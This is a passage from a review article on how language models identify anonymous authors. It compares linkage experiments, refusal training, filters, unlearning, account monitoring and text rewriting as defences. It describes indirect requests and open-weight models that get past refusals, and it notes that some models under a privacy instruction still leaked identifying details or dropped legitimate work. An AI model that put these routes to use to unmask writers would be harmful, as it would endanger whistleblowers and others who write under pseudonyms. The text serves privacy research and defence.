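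In the film experiment, the system linked people more often when they had discussed more films. At 90% precision, it linked 3.1% of people who had discussed a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding, and they probably mention their employer and city more freely than a whistleblower would. The Reddit experiments split one account in two, and the halves of one account probably resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. The selection also favoured easy cases, since everyone in the film experiment had discussed at least one film in both places, and everyone in the experiment on older and newer comments had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap.

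Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should fall less than recall, since a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about an average profile. That seems right for strangers on a large forum but doubtful for colleagues, who share an employer, a town and a line of work. Gloire and Mitra's models made many more errors when the candidates worked on similar topics.

Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that searched the open web. Given 338 Hacker News profiles without direct identifiers, it named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In two small groups of Reddit users, it named 13 of 25 and 9 of 36. To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish the agent, its prompts or its tools. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, and nobody can tell how much of the success came from the language model and how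 much from the search engine.

### Longer lists and missing authors

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn experiment with smaller databases to see how recall changed. These figures are for a precision of 90%.

| Accounts in the database | Search alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
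| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 12% | 45% |

With the reasoning stage, recall falls by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of accounts, so a long list protects people less than one might expect. The table can't be applied directly to a firm with twenty employees, because the system had a summary of each person's whole history on the forum, while the manager has only one complaint.

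A missing author does damage of a different kind, because it turns correct abstentions into chances for a false accusation. Lermen and colleagues express the effect in a formula. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the person sought is in the database at all. Among people who are in it, let $c$ be the share whom the system matches correctly and $w$ the share whom it matches to the wrong account. Among people who aren't in it, let $f$ be the share whom it matches to anybody. The precision is then

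$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi (c + w) + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the three rates are 45%, 0.5% and 1%. Then 99% of the matches are correct if everyone sought is in the database, 83% if one person in ten is, and only 31% if one in a hundred is. A precision measured on complete lists therefore doesn't apply to a case where the author may not be on the list.

To measure the effect, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users with no counterpart in the database. They report that a high enough confidence threshold kept recall at about 9% with 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The experiment is too small to support that claim. Reaching 90% precision under those conditions would require the system to wrongly match at most about one in a million people who have no counterpart. With only 5,000 such people, the researchers must have seen no false matches above the threshold, which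 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, more than 98% of the matches would be wrong. The result is more convincing when matches are more common, such as one person in ten.

Miralles-González and colleagues measured the same problem using short lists and judgements of style. On the 2019 fan fiction, their best model was 89% accurate when the author was always on the list and 76% accurate when the author might be missing and the method could answer "none of these". This is a moderate loss, but they set the threshold for "none of these" using similar texts whose authors they knew. The manager has no such texts and would have to guess the threshold.

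### Biography and style

The high scores in the database experiments are evidence that people can be identified by biographical details, rather than by writing style. Lermen and colleagues point out that their system relies mainly on what people say, such as where they live, what they do for a living and which hobbies they have. For example, it might link two accounts because both belong to a nurse in Portland who keeps snakes. If the nurse disguised their writing style perfectly but still mentioned those details, they would be just as easy to find.

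Gloire and Mitra also attribute their results to content. They claim to have excluded stylistic cues by using only titles and abstracts, but an abstract is still its authors' prose. Their better argument is that accuracy fell from 69% to 42% when the other candidates worked on similar topics. A model that recognised people by style alone should have done about equally well on both sets of candidates.

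The two kinds of clue are hard to separate completely. Miralles-González and colleagues cite earlier research in which many measures of style supposedly independent of topic varied with it. The tests that come closest to isolating style are the *Guardian* pairs, where GPT-4 Turbo reached a likelihood ratio of only about 3, and the neutral paraphrases, where scores ranged from under 24% on emails to 89% on fan fiction. The evidence from language models on stylometry in the strict sense is therefore much more mixed than one would expect from the headline figures for deanonymization.

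### Direct and indirect requests on the same texts

No published study appears to have compared direct and indirect requests on the same texts with a model that refuses the direct ones. That comparison would show how much of the model's ability to identify authors remains accessible through indirect requests.

The closest experiment is by Berman and colleagues, who asked the same models about the same quotations in two ways, once for the author and once only for the context. GPT-5.1 gave the right author for 26.7% of one set of quotations when asked directly and for 13.0% when asked about context. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the figures were 22.5% and 16.4%. Models can therefore name an author without being asked to. But these models were willing to name authors, so when they left a name out, it was probably because they hadn't been asked for it rather than because they were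 withholding it.

In preliminary trials, Gloire and Mitra let the models name likely authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. When the models had five names to choose from, the same kind of question produced the results in the table. This is a looser comparison, because the models in the trials lacked the ability to answer rather than refusing to, but it shows that a list can yield useful answers when an open question does not.

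The database experiments add little on this point. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could block such systems, because each stage resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, but they don't report how often a model refused a stage on privacy grounds. They dropped 83 users because a model would not summarise their comments, but those users had written content that it treated as inappropriate.

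Desai and colleagues, by contrast, recorded many refusals but did not test what the refusing model would reveal in a ranking or a comparison.

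## What developers can do and what it costs

A developer can filter a model's inputs and outputs, remove what the model has learned about a writer, look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, or train the model to decline requests that might expose an author. Researchers have measured how refusals affect direct requests but have hardly tested the other three safeguards on authorship questions.

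### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer collects example requests, pairs each with the reply it wants, and adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more likely. The model then declines new requests that resemble the examples and answers the rest, so whether it declines an indirect request depends on which examples the developer includes. The developer could include requests to rank named colleagues as possible authors, but probably wouldn't include requests to describe a text's style, because editors and language learners often make them.

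Refusals can also come from a standing instruction, which a developer or a business adds to every conversation. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested one on 143 interviews about people's work. A language model wrote the interviews using facts from public pages that real people had linked to when introducing themselves on Reddit, so the texts contained each person's biography but none of their writing style. Wen and Li removed the names and told the models to identify each speaker, giving nearly all of them a search tool. Then they repeated the test with an instruction not to identify anyone. At least one model had already identified the speaker in each interview, so the scores without the instruction are higher than they would be for interviews in general.

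| Model | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning setting | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning setting | 61.5% | 58.0% |
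| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

Across the twelve configurations that Wen and Li tested, the average fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. GPT-5 Mini followed the instruction much better when it reasoned for longer. Llama 4 Maverick mostly failed to follow it, naming someone for 139 of the 143 interviews and getting about 68 right.

The models withheld the name in 989 answers, but 58% of those answers still described the person in some detail. One gave a research field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would probably be enough for a reader to identify the person. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what a model reveals while withholding a name. However, Wen and Li didn't test how often readers could identify people from the descriptions, which covered careers rather than prose style.

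A privacy instruction can also reduce how often models identify people when the user hasn't asked them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two small tables of invented people, one of them anonymised, with only one person in both. When the user asked an ordinary business question about the data, Claude 4.5 matched that person across the tables in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7%, 5% and zero. The tables were neat and had a single match to find, so the instruction may not have the same effect on other data.

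### Provider filters

A filter is a separate program that reads the request, the reply or both, so a company can change it without retraining the model. A filter on replies could also catch a name the user never asked for. It would have much more trouble with style descriptions, because a remark that a writer leaves out "a" and "the" looks the same in a language lesson as in an attempt to identify a whistleblower.

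The only figures on filters come from Desai and colleagues, who counted a few blocked requests for two Anthropic models, most of them about journal reviews. Anthropic's filter probably wasn't designed to catch authorship questions, so these figures don't show that a filter built for that purpose would fail. Nobody has published a test of one.

A company that runs a model's search tool could also filter names out of the search results. Wen and Li's data suggest that this would only partly help. Once the right person's name had appeared in a search result, the models identified that person 91% of the time, so filtering would remove an important source. But in about half of the correct identifications by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, the model had searched for the right name before any result contained it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without a search tool, both models still identified about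 80% of the people.

Filtering search results could also increase false accusations. When a model had the right person in its results but failed to pick them, it named somebody else in 82% of cases. A model whose results leave out the right person might do the same.

### Capability removal and supplied texts

Capability removal would change a model's weights to erase what it learned about a writer. This would limit its ability to name an author from parametric knowledge or to rank candidates given only their names, because both tasks depend on information about the candidates stored in the weights.

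Removing one person's work from the training data would barely affect a model's ability to compare texts, because the user supplies the samples of each candidate's writing. The model needs only a general knowledge of how writers differ, which it has learned from millions of other people. To prevent the comparison, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to notice spelling, punctuation and word choice, which would make it useless for editing.

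Removal would also do nothing for an employee who has never published, since the model has learned nothing about that person.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Machine unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but retraining a large model at each person's request is far too expensive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between removal methods, which try to remove knowledge from the model, and suppression methods, which only try to keep it out of the output. According to the survey, real removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters and may make the model less useful, so suppression is more practical.

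Researchers disagree about how often methods meant to remove knowledge from a model succeed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no form of question brings it back while the weights stay the same. Two common methods pass that test, though the paper acknowledges that light retraining can restore some of what they removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the information must also be gone from the model's internal representations. It argues that existing methods mostly change the last stage, where the model turns those representations into words, and leave the knowledge in place in earlier stages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests across languages.

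Much of this disagreement is about what counts as forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels: the model stops producing the information, the knowledge inside it becomes weaker, or the knowledge is gone. The survey describes the last as an open challenge. Which level a writer needs depends on who might look for them. If a model is available only through a company's chat window, the manager can only ask it questions, and he can't use knowledge that no question brings back. If the weights are public, only removing the knowledge offers lasting protection.

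Two studies tested information about people, and both found that much of it survives unlearning. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 methods, partly on personal details from the Enron emails. Most methods changed little outside the model's final layers. Some resisted recovery better but did more harm to the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues designed an improved method that reduced how much they could recover, but they could still recover some.

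None of these experiments tested whether a model could recognise a writer. Hu and colleagues warn that results about general knowledge may not apply to personal details. Results about personal details may not apply to style either, because a postcode has one correct value to erase, while knowledge of someone's style is spread across everything they have written. Style could well be harder to remove for that reason, but nobody has tested this.

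### What to erase, and what goes with it

Before a developer can make a model forget a writer, someone has to identify which texts it should forget. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), on requests under the European right to be forgotten, points out that existing methods assume this is already known and don't establish which personal data a model has memorised. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with songs and books. A person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song seldom knows which copies, quotations and near-duplicates in the training data it learned the words from. Using simple text searches to find the relevant passages often led to weak suppression.

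Pseudonymous writers who want their posts erased would have to tell the company which posts are theirs, which would create a record that could expose them.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes the intended loss from damage to other knowledge in the same field and in unrelated fields, and criticises most earlier studies for reporting only overall averages. In the Enron data, Chen and colleagues found that forgetting one person's details also affected other people. The effect correlated with how similarly the two people's data had changed the model's weights during training (0.73), but not with who had emailed whom (−0.04). A developer therefore can't predict who else a removal will affect from the person's friends and colleagues.

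Newer methods do better on some measures. *GONE* (2026) reports a method that removed all the target facts and scored 0.839 out of 1 on leaving neighbouring facts intact. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store what they learn from each source in a separate component, which the developer can switch off. With the *Harry Potter* component off, a model still wrote fluently and scored about the same on 200 questions about the books as a model that had not been trained on them. This method would suit a famous novelist whose books are easy to list. To use it for millions of forum users, the developer would have to sort their posts by author before training.

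For a well-known writer, "related abilities" include things readers want, such as discussing the novels or explaining what is unusual about their prose. If training really removed the writer's style from a model, the model could do neither well. It would also be worse at impersonating the writer, which many would consider an improvement.

### Monitoring accounts

A provider can keep a record of each account's use, search across many requests for suspicious patterns, and then warn, limit or close the account. Lermen and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring as a defence against deanonymization and cite a method from Anthropic that monitors computer use through hierarchical summaries. A program summarises single conversations and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a pattern even if each request looks ordinary. But the researchers doubt that monitoring would catch a system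 like their own, because each of its steps looks harmless.

No published study measures how well monitoring detects attempts to identify authors. In principle, monitoring is better suited to component judgements than the other safeguards are, because it can take into account what a user has already learned. For example, it could detect a pattern when a user compares one complaint with the emails of twenty employees in turn, though not from a single question about the complaint's style.

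Monitoring itself puts users' privacy at risk, because the provider has to keep what people write, usually under their real names. An employee who drafts a complaint with an assistant's help leaves a copy in their own account. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over conversations. Machine Zone went to court to learn who had reviewed it on Glassdoor, and a company in its position might also seek conversations with an assistant.

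Some people use services that pass on their questions without their names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise them by comparing anonymous conversations with earlier ones from named accounts. Among about 30 programmers with earlier conversations on record, this method linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75%. Among 500 to 1,500 such users of a general chatbot, it did so for at most about 10%. Both results allow a wrong match for one in ten people with no earlier record, so for the general chatbot, wrong matches could easily outnumber right ones. The result for programmers is more worrying, especially as they wrote fewer than about 60 words in half of their conversations.

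A provider could better protect users' privacy by storing only a count of authorship questions per account and deleting the text. But it then couldn't tell whether someone who had asked fifty such questions was asking about one colleague or fifty historical poets.

### Safeguards and kinds of request

Only two cells in this table rest on measurements.

| Request | Refusal training | Provider filter | Removing memory of the writer | Monitoring |
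|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the author | Measured: large effect in Claude Code, small through the API | Measured: very few blocks, apparently for other reasons | Inferred: strong, if the removal is real | Inferred: useful against bulk searches |
| Describe the style | Inferred: weak, because so many harmless users ask | Inferred: weak | Inferred: almost none | Inferred: weak for a single request |
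| Judge whether two texts share an author | Inferred: could be strong if training covers it | Inferred: moderate | Inferred: almost none | Inferred: useful if comparisons repeat |
| Rank names without samples | Inferred: could be strong if training covers it | Inferred: moderate | Inferred: strong for writers the model knew | Inferred: useful if rankings repeat |
| Compare with known samples | Inferred: could be strong if training covers it | Inferred: moderate | Inferred: almost none | Inferred: useful if comparisons repeat |

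The experiments with privacy instructions make the more hopeful guesses in the column on refusals somewhat more plausible, but the experiments used biographies and tables of data, so they don't fill any of the cells.

### Are refusals worth having?

Desai and colleagues want developers to make models refuse authorship questions more often. The case for this is that refusals stop casual misuse and make determined misuse more expensive. Lermen and colleagues point out that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator could also find, and that the new danger is how cheap the work has become. If low cost is the problem, a safeguard that raises the cost helps even if some people get past it.

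Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 26% of the Reddit comments through Claude Code, compared with about 1% through the API, so the same model can refuse much more often than it usually does. No study has tested whether refusals deter anyone by following users afterward to see how many gave up. Some probably would, and a manager with a grievance and an hour to spare is more easily put off than a company with a legal budget.

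Critics correctly object that the model can still do the task. When Wen and Li tested models under the privacy instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names, but its searches found the right person for 62% of the interviews, and it described the identifying evidence in nearly every answer that withheld a name. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting also gave no correct names, but it found the right person for only 18% of the interviews and did not describe the evidence. The two models have the same score but offer very different protection, so the objection is much stronger against a refusal that leaves out only the name than against one that ends the task.

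The other objection is that anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the privacy instruction almost perfectly, but whoever runs such a model decides which instructions it gets. How much this matters depends on how well open-weight models can identify people from text, and the results of the two main studies seem to conflict. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the reviewer for 5.4% of the ICML reviews, compared with 55.4% for Fable 5.2. On Wen and Li's full set of 822 interviews, however, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five best configurations, all of which scored between 47.0% and 48.3%. Even without search, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers.

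The tasks explain some of this difference. Models could look up the many biographical facts in the interviews, but they had to attribute the reviews from memory, with far fewer personal details. The choice of models probably explains some of it too. Wen and Li didn't test Claude or any GPT-6 model, and Desai and colleagues tried only one open-weight model on human authors, and it wasn't the best available.

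A related test roughly indicates how far behind open-weight models are. When Desai and colleagues asked models whether a text's prose and its ideas each came from a person or an AI, Fable 5.2 got both right 91% of the time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%, slightly above the 59% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 2025. If inferring authorship follows the same pattern, open-weight models are about a year behind. Refusals by the leading companies would then mostly delay exposure rather than prevent it, because a complaint posted today will still be online when better open-weight models arrive.

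Refusals therefore protect people with a lot of public writing the most, because only the strongest closed models can recognise them without other help. They give less protection to someone whose text contains facts anyone can search for. They also do little for the manager's employees if he is willing to run a model himself. In tests by Hu, Zheng and Huang, Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, picked the right blogger or reviewer from ten candidates about 85% of the time.

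### The cost to legitimate users

A literary scholar gives a model an unsigned pamphlet and essays by five possible authors. A forensic linguist gives it a threatening letter and a suspect's emails. A teacher gives it an essay that doesn't sound like the student and three earlier ones that do. All three ask whether the same person wrote the texts. A stalker with an anonymous post and a former partner's letters would ask the same question, and so would someone who receives anonymous threats and wants to know whether a former partner is sending them.

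Harmful requests are presumably a small minority, so even a careful safeguard would stop more harmless people than harmful ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 authorship requests come from someone who means harm, and a safeguard stops 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would stop 9 harmful requests and about 50 legitimate ones.

Only Ko and colleagues measured this kind of drawback. They compared how often a model completed its assigned task before and after they added the privacy instruction.

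| Request | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after | Claude 4.5 before | Claude 4.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 87% | 77% | 97% | 92% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 85% | 79% | 98% | 82% |
| Find a named person's anonymous record | 87% | 82% | 99% | 45% |

In the last row, the instruction reduced correct matches to 3% or less for both models, but Claude 4.5 also stopped doing much of the legitimate work, while GPT-5 still did nearly all of it. The amount of legitimate work lost therefore depends heavily on how a model applies a rule. Ko and colleagues counted only whether the model finished the task, so the figures don't show whether its answers became worse.

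Specialists may lose less than these numbers suggest. Scholars attributed texts using word counts long before language models existed, and a forensic linguist needs a method with known error rates, which a chat model does not offer. A refusal may even help the teacher. Suppose that 3 of 30 students handed in somebody else's work and that the model is right about 80% of essays. On average it would flag 2.4 of the 3 and 5.4 of the other 27, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false. A broad rule would most hurt people who want comments on style for ordinary reasons, which is a good argument for continuing to allow most style descriptions.

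Providers could try to tell users apart by their purpose, but anybody can claim to be a scholar. Checking credentials would help professionals but shut out independent researchers and most people who receive threats. People with credentials can also still do harm. The manager, for example, has a real business and could honestly describe his question as an internal investigation.

Request volume is easier to measure, but it is often misleading. A scholar may compare thousands of texts and a teacher a whole class's essays, while a stalker needs only one or two answers. Volume is useful for detecting mass exposure, such as matching every account on a forum to a real name, but it is of very little use for detecting an attack on one person.

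The status of the person sought is probably the most useful of the three. An unsigned complaint about last month's wages almost certainly comes from a living person who chose not to sign it and could be dismissed if named. The author of an eighteenth-century pamphlet faces no such risk. A provider can often distinguish these cases using the text alone, without learning anything about the user. This would spare most literary scholars a refusal, but it wouldn't help the linguist, the teacher or the person receiving threats, since they are asking about living people.

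A rule for when to refuse to name an author has to depend on what the user has supplied, not on whether the model recognises the writer. Otherwise the refusal itself reveals information, as it did with database auditors that used the true answer to decide whether to release it. A model that declined every request to identify the author of a recent unsigned complaint would avoid this, but it would also refuse some people with good reasons to ask.

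## Rewriting a text to hide its author

Refusals, filters and monitoring protect a writer only if the person trying to identify them uses a model with these safeguards. Rewriting the text before publishing it doesn't depend on the model's developer. Whether a model names an author, describes the style or compares the text with old emails, it uses the same words, so removing a telling habit makes each result less informative. Rewriting also works against open-weight models and plain word counts. Hiding the connection is no substitute for rewriting because, as Wang points out, attribution methods need only the message and work just as well on one sent from a throwaway email address.

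But the writer can't change the emails the manager already has, or what a model learned in training. A rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the facts, which are sometimes enough to identify the author.

In the Machine Zone illustration, Wang also translated the stand-in review into German and back, using software on a personal computer. This changed only a few words, but the classifier that had ranked the true author first out of 17 now ranked them third. That rank would still leave them on a short list of suspects.

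### Disguising one's own style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt named this field in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012). They recruited 45 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected at least 6,500 words of each person's earlier formal writing. Each participant then wrote an obfuscation essay and an imitation essay of about 500 words each. In the obfuscation essay, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do so. In the imitation essay, they described a day in their life in the style of Cormac McCarthy, after reading an excerpt from his novel *The Road*. Both disguises reduced the accuracy of the best attribution method to roughly chance. The researchers also tested machine translation into another language and back on other texts, and found it less effective.

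Brennan and colleagues used a weak baseline. They compared these results with the method's accuracy on the participants' earlier writing, where one person's texts often share a subject. An essay about a neighbourhood would have been harder to attribute even if its author hadn't tried to hide. To separate the effect of the disguise from that of the subject, they needed a control group that wrote the same essay without any disguise.

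Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, reran the original data and got similar results. They then recruited new participants in 2019 and had them all describe their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned each person to obfuscate their style, imitate another writer's or write without disguise, and also ran the undisguised essays through Google Translate. The table shows how often a classifier using 552 features, such as function words and letter sequences, picked the right author.

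| Disguise | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Translation through German and Japanese | 28.9% | 23.6% |
| Translation through German | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Translation through Japanese | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Imitation | 21.5% | – |
| Obfuscation | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Chance | 10.0% | 5.0% |

In the original data, the same kind of classifier was right about 82% of the time on earlier writing, even with 40 candidates. The control group's much lower scores suggest that a large part of the drop Brennan and colleagues saw came from the new writing task rather than the disguise. The disguises still worked: with ten candidates, being ranked first has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 for an undisguised essay, 2.5 for an imitation and 1.5 for an obfuscated one. With twenty candidates, as in the manager's firm, obfuscation left the classifier no better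 than chance.

These figures come from only 17 to 27 writers per group. Wang and colleagues report very strong statistical significance, but their tests compare accuracy over 1,000 random sets of candidates drawn from those same few writers, so the results look more certain than they are. Imitation worked better than obfuscation in the original study but worse in the replication, perhaps because McCarthy's style suits a story about one's day better than a description of a neighbourhood.

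Disguising a text can also endanger the other candidates. With ten candidates, a manager who always accused the top-ranked one would accuse the wrong person 63% of the time without a disguise and 86% of the time with one.

### Paraphrasing by a current model

People find it hard to write in an unfamiliar style, but a language model can do it in seconds. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of each text less identifiable while preserving its content. They produced two rewrites of each text, had Opus 5.5 and Argon name the author, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of authors named correctly.

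| Collection | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Journal reviews (about 700) | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting cut the identification rate by more than 60% for private reviews, but only six people wrote those reviews. For papers, Opus 5.5's score fell by about four papers out of 118. That could be chance, because its score varied between 21.6% and 25.6% in three identical runs that Desai and colleagues did on another sample of texts.

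Subject matter probably explains much of the difference between papers and reviews. A paper describes its authors' own research, and Opus 5.5 could often name an author from the title and abstract alone. But a review discusses somebody else's work. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 2.0% of 789 journal reviews when it had only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and for 28.4% when it had the full review. Most of the evidence about a reviewer is therefore in the review itself, and a rewrite can remove some of it. Subject matter doesn't explain why journal reviews benefited less from rewriting than private ones.

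Rewriting also did little to hide the writers the model knew best. Opus 5.5 had rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar. It named the writer for 32 of those stories when given the originals, and for an average of 27.5 when given the rewrites. A model that knows a novelist well may recognise the themes as well as the sentences, and a paraphrase has to keep the subject even if it smooths out the syntax. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, it cited the combination of fragmentary syntax and subject matter.

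Desai and colleagues didn't test the rewrites on Fable 5.2, their strongest model, which would probably name more of the authors.

### Rewriting guided by the attribution system

A general request to paraphrase doesn't specify which writing habits could reveal the author. Zhang and Zhang used their attribution system to identify them. The system analysed an article, listed the features that had pointed to its author, such as sentence length or a favourite technical term, and turned them into instructions for the rewrite. The researchers compared this guided method with plain paraphrasing in two tests on news articles.

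| Defence | Recognising target reporters (F1) | True author among the top three, open search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 in the first test against a single target. Plain paraphrasing removed more than three-quarters of the successes in the open search but hardly affected the test with known targets. The manager's situation is closer to the test with known targets because he has a short list and plenty of samples.

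The guided method had a large advantage in this comparison because the system that scored the rewrites had also supplied the reasoning that guided them. Another system might rely on features that the rewrite did not change. Zhang and Zhang also report that the rewrites largely kept the meaning of the originals, which they checked by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how much the extra protection changed the meaning.

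### Small models on the writer's own computer

*Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) compared five rewriting models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three small open-weight models that can run on a personal computer. The models rewrote samples of earlier writing by the 45 people in the Brennan study. Three attribution methods, trained on other samples by the same people, then tried to identify the author of each text. One used function words, one used a wider set of style features, and the third was RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

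| Rewriting model | Function words | Wider style features | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 (small) | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Ministral (small) | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 41% | 56% |

The higher scores have margins of error of about ten percentage points either way, but the gap between the small models and GPT-4o is far larger. Wang suggests that the small models disrupt patterns of meaning that RoBERTa relies on. Another possibility is that they simply change more of the text, including things the writer wanted to keep.

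To check for this, Wang used two measures. PINC measures how much of the wording is new. If $S_n$ and $R_n$ are the sets of $n$-word sequences in the original and the rewrite,

$$\mathrm{PINC} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\left(1-\frac{|S_n \cap R_n|}{|R_n|}\right)$$

A score of 0 means every sequence in the rewrite also occurs in the original, and 1 means none does. The other measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context. A good disguise scores high on both measures. Wang also read the rewrites with the lowest BERTScores and concluded that small models with simple instructions can preserve the meaning and produce inconspicuous prose. More elaborate instructions, such as to write as an invented person, often weakened the protection.

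Similarity scores are poor at catching changes to single facts. If a rewrite of a complaint about unpaid overtime moved the overtime from March to May, the score would barely change, but the employer could use the error to discredit the whole complaint.

Part of the apparent contradiction between Wang's results and those of Desai and colleagues comes from the models they tested against. Wang found near-perfect protection against classifiers trained only on a few thousand words by each candidate. Desai and colleagues used much stronger models that also have information about who works on which subject. Neither study tested whether rewriting with a small local model protects against a current frontier model, the case that matters most to someone who wants to keep a draft private.

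### Attribution methods that adapt

A fair test of rewriting has to allow for an opponent who knows the text was rewritten. That opponent could train an adaptive attribution method on samples rewritten in the same way as the questioned text, to separate the habits that the rewriting model adds to everyone's prose from the differences that remain between authors.

None of the experiments above used such a method. The classifiers in the replication and in Wang's dissertation learned only from unaltered writing. Desai and colleagues used the same prompt for originals and rewrites, with no mention of rewriting. Zhang and Zhang adapted the disguise to the attribution system but don't report adapting the system to the disguise. These results therefore probably overstate the protection a writer would have against a determined opponent.

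Some evidence suggests that an opponent could adapt to rewriting. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could guess which translation program and intermediate languages had produced a text. They see no immediate threat to the author, since knowing the program doesn't reveal the person. But an opponent who knows the program could also run samples by known authors through it. Current models can recognise model-written prose too. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those texts were written from scratch, so a person's text that a model has rewritten may be harder to trace to a developer.

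### What the writer gives up

Style conveys humour, politeness and attitude as well as identity, so a rewrite that hides the author also changes how the text comes across. A complaint about wages can still make its point in a bland rewrite, though it may persuade fewer people. Fiction loses more, because many readers come for the voice. Rewriting also gives novelists very little protection. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, it lowered the identification rate for stories by only three or four percentage points.

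Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. Wang and colleagues found that drastic changes were rare in their translations, but one person's job as a drywall "installator" became drywall "information", and a misspelt "footbal" became "foot bales". The translation program also left the misspelling "optomistic" unchanged, which could give its author away. Language models make fewer crude mistakes, but a writer still has to check every sentence of the rewrite.

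A rewritten text may also read as machine-written. In a sample of documents that expressed a person's ideas in AI prose, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 81% of cases. Some of those documents had only very light edits, so full rewrites are probably easier to detect. Readers who notice the AI prose may dismiss a true complaint as a fabrication, and in a firm where only two people use such tools, suspicion would fall on those two. But Fable 5.2 also recognised the ideas as human in 99% of the documents, so machine-written prose can still show that a person had something to report.

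The most serious drawback for a whistleblower may be disclosure. Argon runs on Google's computers, so anyone who uses it as Desai and colleagues did sends Google the original draft, which is more revealing than the published version. An employer or government that monitors internet traffic may also notice the visit to the service. Wang and colleagues call this an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower facing such an opponent and argue that any automatic disguise must work offline. They used Google's online service in their own study, with volunteers who had nothing to hide.

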